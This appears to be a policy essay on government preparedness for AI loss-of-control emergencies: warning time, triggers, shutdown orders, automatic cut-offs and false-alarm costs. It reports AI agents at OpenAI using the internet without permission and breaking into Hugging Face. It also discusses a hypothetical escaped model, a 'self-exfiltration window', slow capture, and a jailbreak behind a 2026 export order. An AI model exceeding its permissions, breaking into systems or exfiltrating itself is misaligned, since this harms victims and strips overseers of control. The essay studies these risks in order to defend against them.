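Some of the contacts between countries already exist. The AI testing institutes of several countries, including Britain's, belong to an international network and have tested models together, so their technical staff know each other. But these staff are not on call for emergencies at night and cannot order a data centre to act. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair of a conference held there at the same time called for international crisis-management mechanisms,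 but the new organisation will need time to build any.

A useful network could start with something much simpler than a treaty. Suppose a model escapes from a company in San Francisco and begins running on rented machines in Sydney. An Australian duty officer needs to reach someone in the United States who can confirm what the model is and how dangerous it is. The American official needs assurance that someone will take the machines offline and preserve the evidence. The two governments could cover this in an agreement of a few pages that gives a phone number for each side, lists the facts to exchange in the first hour and sets out who pays if the warning turns out to be wrong.

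Cooperation would be harder between rivals. The United States would hesitate to tell China what a stolen American model can do, and China might suspect that a request to shut down a data centre was sabotage. They could still exchange the network addresses of infected machines and a description of how the system spreads, neither of which would help anyone build a better model. Governments could also rehearse the exchange before relying on it. The World Health Organization ran a similar exercise in April 2026, in which several countries practised sharing information and mobilising staff during a simulated outbreak.

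## Do the proposals assume too much warning?

A phone number for the right official in Washington helps only if somebody notices the emergency in time to call it. Most of the proposals depend on warning time, the interval between the moment a government recognises a threat and the moment action can no longer prevent severe harm. The objection is that in the worst emergencies this interval will be too short for a plan to matter:

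1. A plan does nothing until somebody recognises a trigger.
2. Recognising a trigger depends on information that AI companies hold.
3. In a fast emergency, the time left after recognition is shorter than the time the response takes.
4. So the plan fails in the emergencies where it matters most.

The third step can be written as an inequality. Let T be the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point of no return, D the delay before the government recognises what is happening, and R the time its response takes. The warning time is T − D, and the plan works only if R < T − D. A government can improve its chances by reducing D or R, but if T is very short, neither may be enough.

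This argument draws mostly on work by people who support emergency planning. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for declaring a loss-of-control emergency, and Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies could choose whether to give government testers access to their models. Gruetzemacher warns that some loss-of-control events could happen faster than people can make decisions. They all use these points to argue for more preparation, but a sceptic can accept the points and conclude that the preparation will not work.

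### Would anyone agree that the alarm had sounded?

The best-known argument that AI will give no clear alarm is older than any of these proposals. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a fire alarm tells people about a fire and also lets them know that everyone else has heard, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky expected no event before artificial general intelligence to serve as such an alarm, because people could always explain away the latest advance.

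OpenAI's staff were in a slightly similar position in June 2026, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity and they decided not to stop the test. Most security alerts turn out to be harmless, so the decision may have looked reasonable at the time. Much of the difficulty with triggers is that the first sign of an emergency usually resembles many earlier false alarms.

AI companies have tried to solve this with frontier safety policies, which tie safeguards to particular abilities so that nobody has to predict when the abilities will arrive. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They compare AI thresholds with climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a dangerous threshold lies can block joint action.

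Officials can disagree about how to apply even a careful warning scale, as the Hugging Face breach shows. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 for loss of control. One official could choose level 1, which covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, because the breach began in a test. Another could choose level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. A third could argue for level 4, which includes measurable harm and cases that combine three or more warning signs. The institute also says that all seven of its warning signs have already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use, so a duty officer could not conclude from the presence of a sign alone that something has changed.

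But disagreement does not always prevent action. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, although the company disputed the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that mostly consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

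Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that many specialists were also puzzled about what made these two models uniquely risky. Without an agreed trigger, a government may do nothing, or a few officials may act on whatever evidence alarms them.

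The first premise is therefore strongest for triggers based on a model's capabilities or intentions. It is weaker for physical events, such as a file of model weights leaving a developer's network, because people can agree that the file has left even if they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

### What the 2026 model reviews reveal

The US government has improved its access to information since 2024, though mostly about models that companies are about to release. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies under the NSA's classified tests of hacking ability. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government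 to choose those partners.

The companies soon had reasons to take part. On June 24, *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models and that the White House was pressing Meta to join them. By then, Anthropic's models had been offline for almost two weeks. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The broad launch was approved around July 8, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests, a programme is voluntary in name only.

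Outsiders cannot easily judge how useful the reviews are, because the White House finalised the framework in August and kept it private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may see it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines only one political party getting early access to a new model before an election.

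The larger weakness for emergency planning is that the 30-day period depends on a planned release. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so that period would never have started. A tool flagged the agents' activity on June 27, the day after OpenAI previewed a different model at the government's request. The company and the government were in close contact that week, but apparently about that model's launch. Another weakness is that the order's tests measure hacking, while the early signs in the 2024 loss-of-control scenario were faster AI research and a growing ability to deceive.

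Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said in August that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents and better information about how companies use models internally. The reviews do not formally provide any of these. They might make companies less candid, because after June a developer could reasonably fear losing a product over an awkward test result.

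But developers do not hold all the information, and other companies sometimes see a problem first. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. Transformer says the jailbreak report behind the June order apparently came from Amazon. If a government gives victims, cloud providers and rival developers an easy way to report what they see, it does not have to wait for the developer, although it may still need the developer to explain the reports.

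### A worked timeline

In the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, the research runs out of control over a few days to a few months. Wasil and colleagues do not say when it becomes too late to act, so suppose that point comes 3, 30 or 90 days after the first alarming sign.

Suppose also that the government recognises the emergency either after 1 day, because a developer reports the sign at once, or after 23 days. The longer delay runs from the June 27 alert to July 20, when OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The table adds response times from real cases to each delay.

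| Response | Time it takes | Finished, if recognition takes 1 day | Finished, if recognition takes 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing power, like the one in June 2026 | Under a day | Day 2 | Day 24 |
| Directive with a two-day deadline, like CISA's in 2024 | 2 days | Day 3 | Day 25 |
| New law, at the speed of the CARES Act | About 8 days | Day 9 | Day 31 |
| Emergency rule, like the vaccination rule of 2021 | About 8 weeks | Day 57 | Day 79 |
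| Ordinary rule | 2 to 3 years | Years later | Years later |

If the point of no return is on day 3 and recognition takes a day, only an order under an existing power arrives in time. The directive takes effect just as the chance to act ends. With the longer recognition delay, the point of no return passes almost three weeks before anybody recognises the emergency, so improving the response would not help.

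In the 30-day version, the order and the directive arrive in time even after the longer delay, but the new law arrives one day late. With 90 days, everything except the ordinary rule can work. The objection is therefore right about the fastest emergencies, and about moderately fast ones when the response requires a new law. It is much weaker when the government already has the powers it needs.

Some of these times are optimistic. The June order took effect immediately, but the table leaves out the time officials had already spent trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Congress passed the CARES Act quickly because almost everyone agreed there was an emergency. The table also assumes that the company obeys and its off switch works.

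However, the point of no return may come some time after a company loses control. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread copies of itself widely. Until it does, it still depends on particular computers that people can find and disconnect. Nobody knows how long the window would last, but it could give officials a second chance if the first warning came too late.

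### What forecasting errors add

Even a government that responds quickly can be unprepared if a dangerous AI ability arrives years earlier than it expected. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared predictions from a forecasting contest with AI models' later results. The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7 percent in June 2022. That month Google's Minerva model scored about 50 percent.

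Specialists can misjudge their own field too. Egan and colleagues cite a survey in which most virologists did not expect a model to outperform a top team until after 2030, but o3 was already beating most experts in 2025.

Two examples are too few to show how often experts are surprised, but they are a good reason not to schedule preparations around a forecast. An office that planned to finish its playbook a year before experts expected a dangerous ability could easily finish it a year late. Britain's two-year horizon for emerging risks has the same problem, because an ability that seems distant can arrive within two years.

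The examples are weaker evidence about warning time itself, because an unexpectedly high test score is not an emergency. Models also usually improve over months, so an office that checks test results monthly can correct its expectations long before a forecaster's deadline. Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend that governments watch for signposts agreed in advance and revise their priorities when one appears. Such monitoring works less well for abilities that companies develop and use internally, because outsiders may not be able to measure them until later.

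### How much warning each proposal needs

The objection affects some proposals much more than others. The table sorts the main ones by how much warning they would need once an emergency began. The times are rough estimates.

| Proposal | Warning needed | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened infrastructure, such as hospitals that can run without their networks | None | Years of building and spending |
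| Automatic cut-offs | None for officials, but a sensor has to detect the problem | A tested mechanism and a limit that sets it off |
| Pre-assigned roles | Minutes to hours | A list of names, kept up to date |
| Playbooks | Hours to days | Months of drafting, then drills |
| Shutdown orders | Hours to days, while the model is still within reach | A legal power and a working switch |
| New laws or rules | More than a week | Nothing |

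The measures that can work with the least warning are mostly those that take the most preparation. Assigning roles in advance is a useful exception. It takes a few weeks and speeds up both reporting and response, because whoever sees the first sign knows whom to tell, and the person they tell knows who can act.

#### Measures that work without warning

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), makes a case for resilience that does not depend on a single catastrophe. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems so complicated and tightly connected that nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Because companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems, Jackson thinks it plausible that medium-sized AI accidents, each costing millions to billions of dollars, will become common. A country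 that copes well with them could eventually gain more from AI than a rival that developed it first.

If Jackson is right, hardening infrastructure would recover some of its cost before any emergency. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against a rogue agent, a criminal or a faulty update, even if its staff don't know which one they face. That also makes the disagreement about triggers less important.

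In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) want protections in place before changing course becomes too expensive. They compare the spread of AI in critical infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. As AI displaces workers, they expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. Ordinary business decisions, such as letting an AI system run part of the power grid without operators, can therefore shorten the warning time.

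Resilience has limits. Backup pumps would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen model, and no hospital can prepare for every pathogen. If people could not regain control, good infrastructure might only slow the losses.

#### Decisions made in advance

A government can also shorten R by deciding before the emergency. Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers work this way, and would leave the system disconnected if the mechanism failed. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even if detection and verification are poor, which is close to a direct answer to the objection.

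OpenAI could have used a modest form of advance authorisation, such as a rule that paused any test in which an agent used the internet without permission. This might have stopped the agents in late May, weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The company would have lost some research time whenever the rule paused a test unnecessarily. Advance authorisation can also cover people. For example, a duty officer could have standing permission to isolate a few suspicious servers for six hours if the official in charge did not answer within 15 minutes.

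Automatic triggers work best for small measures that are easy to undo. Because a mistake would do so much damage, Gruetzemacher advises against using them to shut down critical infrastructure, except perhaps in extreme cases where people can no longer respond. So the largest measures, which a government would need in the worst emergencies, are the least safe to automate.

#### Slower emergencies

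Many emergencies may develop slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than suddenly. Wasil and colleagues' scenario can take months, and the first signs of the agents' behaviour at OpenAI came about six weeks before the break-in. Planning for emergencies that unfold over weeks or months is worthwhile even if the plan would fail in a three-day one.

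A slow emergency can still be hard to notice. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which people depend more and more on AI over several years and gradually lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control. T is very long, but D might be just as long, because no single event would prompt a meeting. Regular reviews of how much essential work people could still do without AI would be more useful than a trigger.

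### The case for building capacity early

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" assumes that a government will need years to build the institutions required to govern transformative AI, so it cannot wait until the technology exists. Short warning times would strengthen this case for starting now, because staff, legal powers and secure communications all take longer to arrange than the emergency is likely to last.

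In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments could improvise very few emergency capabilities in time, which supports this. They were rating their own scenarios, but the result fits the timeline above. In the 3-day version, and in the 30-day version after the longer delay, every response that arrives in time relies on a power created earlier.

Building capacity early also makes disagreement less of a problem, because officials who disagree about how likely an emergency is could still agree to start with coordination. Later they would face the harder question of when to use a drastic power, but by then they would have that power and better information.

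The argument's weakness is that it sets no clear limit on preparation, since someone can always say that one more capability might be needed and would take years to build. Winter and Bullock limit it to policies that add a lot of safety without greatly harming innovation, which probably covers expert staff, reporting channels and drills. It is less clear whether a broad power to shut down models qualifies, because its mere existence may worry investors and tempt politicians.

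### The cost of a false alarm

A government that fears having too little warning will want a sensitive trigger, and a sensitive trigger produces more false alarms. How sensitive it should be depends partly on the cost of acting needlessly. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of acting when it is false, and H the harm that acting prevents when it is real, after subtracting the cost of the action. Acting on a false alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and ignoring a real one has an expected cost of pH. Officials should therefore act if:

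p > C / (C + H)

The table uses invented costs and assumes that each measure would work equally well.

| Measure | Cost if needless | Act above this probability, if it prevents $10 billion of harm | Act above this probability, if it prevents $100 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one internal test | $1 million | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Isolate some rented machines | $10 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
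| Switch off a popular model for weeks | $1 billion | 9% | 1% |
| Shut down large parts of the internet | $100 billion | 91% | 50% |

A single trigger for all four would be a bad idea. If officials set it at 9 percent, they would wait far too long to pause a test and would shut down the internet far too readily. Cheap measures are also valuable when there is little warning, because an official who can isolate a few machines for $10 million can act on a faint suspicion, while one who can only switch off the whole model has to wait for better evidence.

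Waiting is also risky when warning time is short, because a real emergency may become unstoppable while officials investigate. Suppose an alarm has a 5 percent chance of being real, a needless shutdown costs $1 billion and a justified one prevents $100 billion of harm. Shutting the model down at once has an expected cost of $950 million. If a one-day investigation would show whether the alarm is real, and a tenth of real emergencies would become unstoppable during that day, waiting has an expected cost of $500 million, so officials should investigate first. If half of real emergencies would become unstoppable, the expected cost of waiting rises to $2.5 billion, and officials should shut the model down at once. The two choices have the same expected cost when the share is 19 percent.

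Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. In an illustrative clause for a different kind of AI law, LawAI suggested waiting until an automated test had error rates of no more than 1 percent in each direction. Suppose a detector that good screened 1,000 suspicious reports a year, of which one was a real emergency. It would probably catch the emergency but also raise about ten false alarms, so about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. According to the table, officials who expected to prevent $100 billion of harm should switch off a model at every alarm. In practice, they would probably start ignoring the detector after three or four needless shutdowns, and might then miss the real emergency.

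The formula can also justify almost any measure if H is large enough. Someone who believes that an AI system might end human civilisation can set H so high that even a tiny probability would justify shutting down the internet. Officials cannot measure such probabilities reliably, and the shutdown would certainly harm people. Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence before the most destructive measures are used, which is a sensible safeguard, though some of those measures would then come too late.

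The June 2026 order may not have been a false alarm. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. But an official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. The government withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to take further steps against misuse of Fable's hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, an explanation too vague to check whether the alarm was right.

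The order does show that officials can switch a model off much faster than they can agree to switch it back on. Anthropic suspended access to both models the same day, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates their return to July 1, 19 days later. If a needless 19-day shutdown costs $1 billion, and the cost is proportional to the shutdown's length, a two-day shutdown would cost about $100 million. For an emergency that threatened $10 billion of harm, that could lower the trigger from 9 percent to about 1 percent. A government that wants to act on weaker warnings should therefore prepare the restart as carefully as the shutdown, by deciding beforehand who will examine the model, what they need to see and how soon they have to answer.
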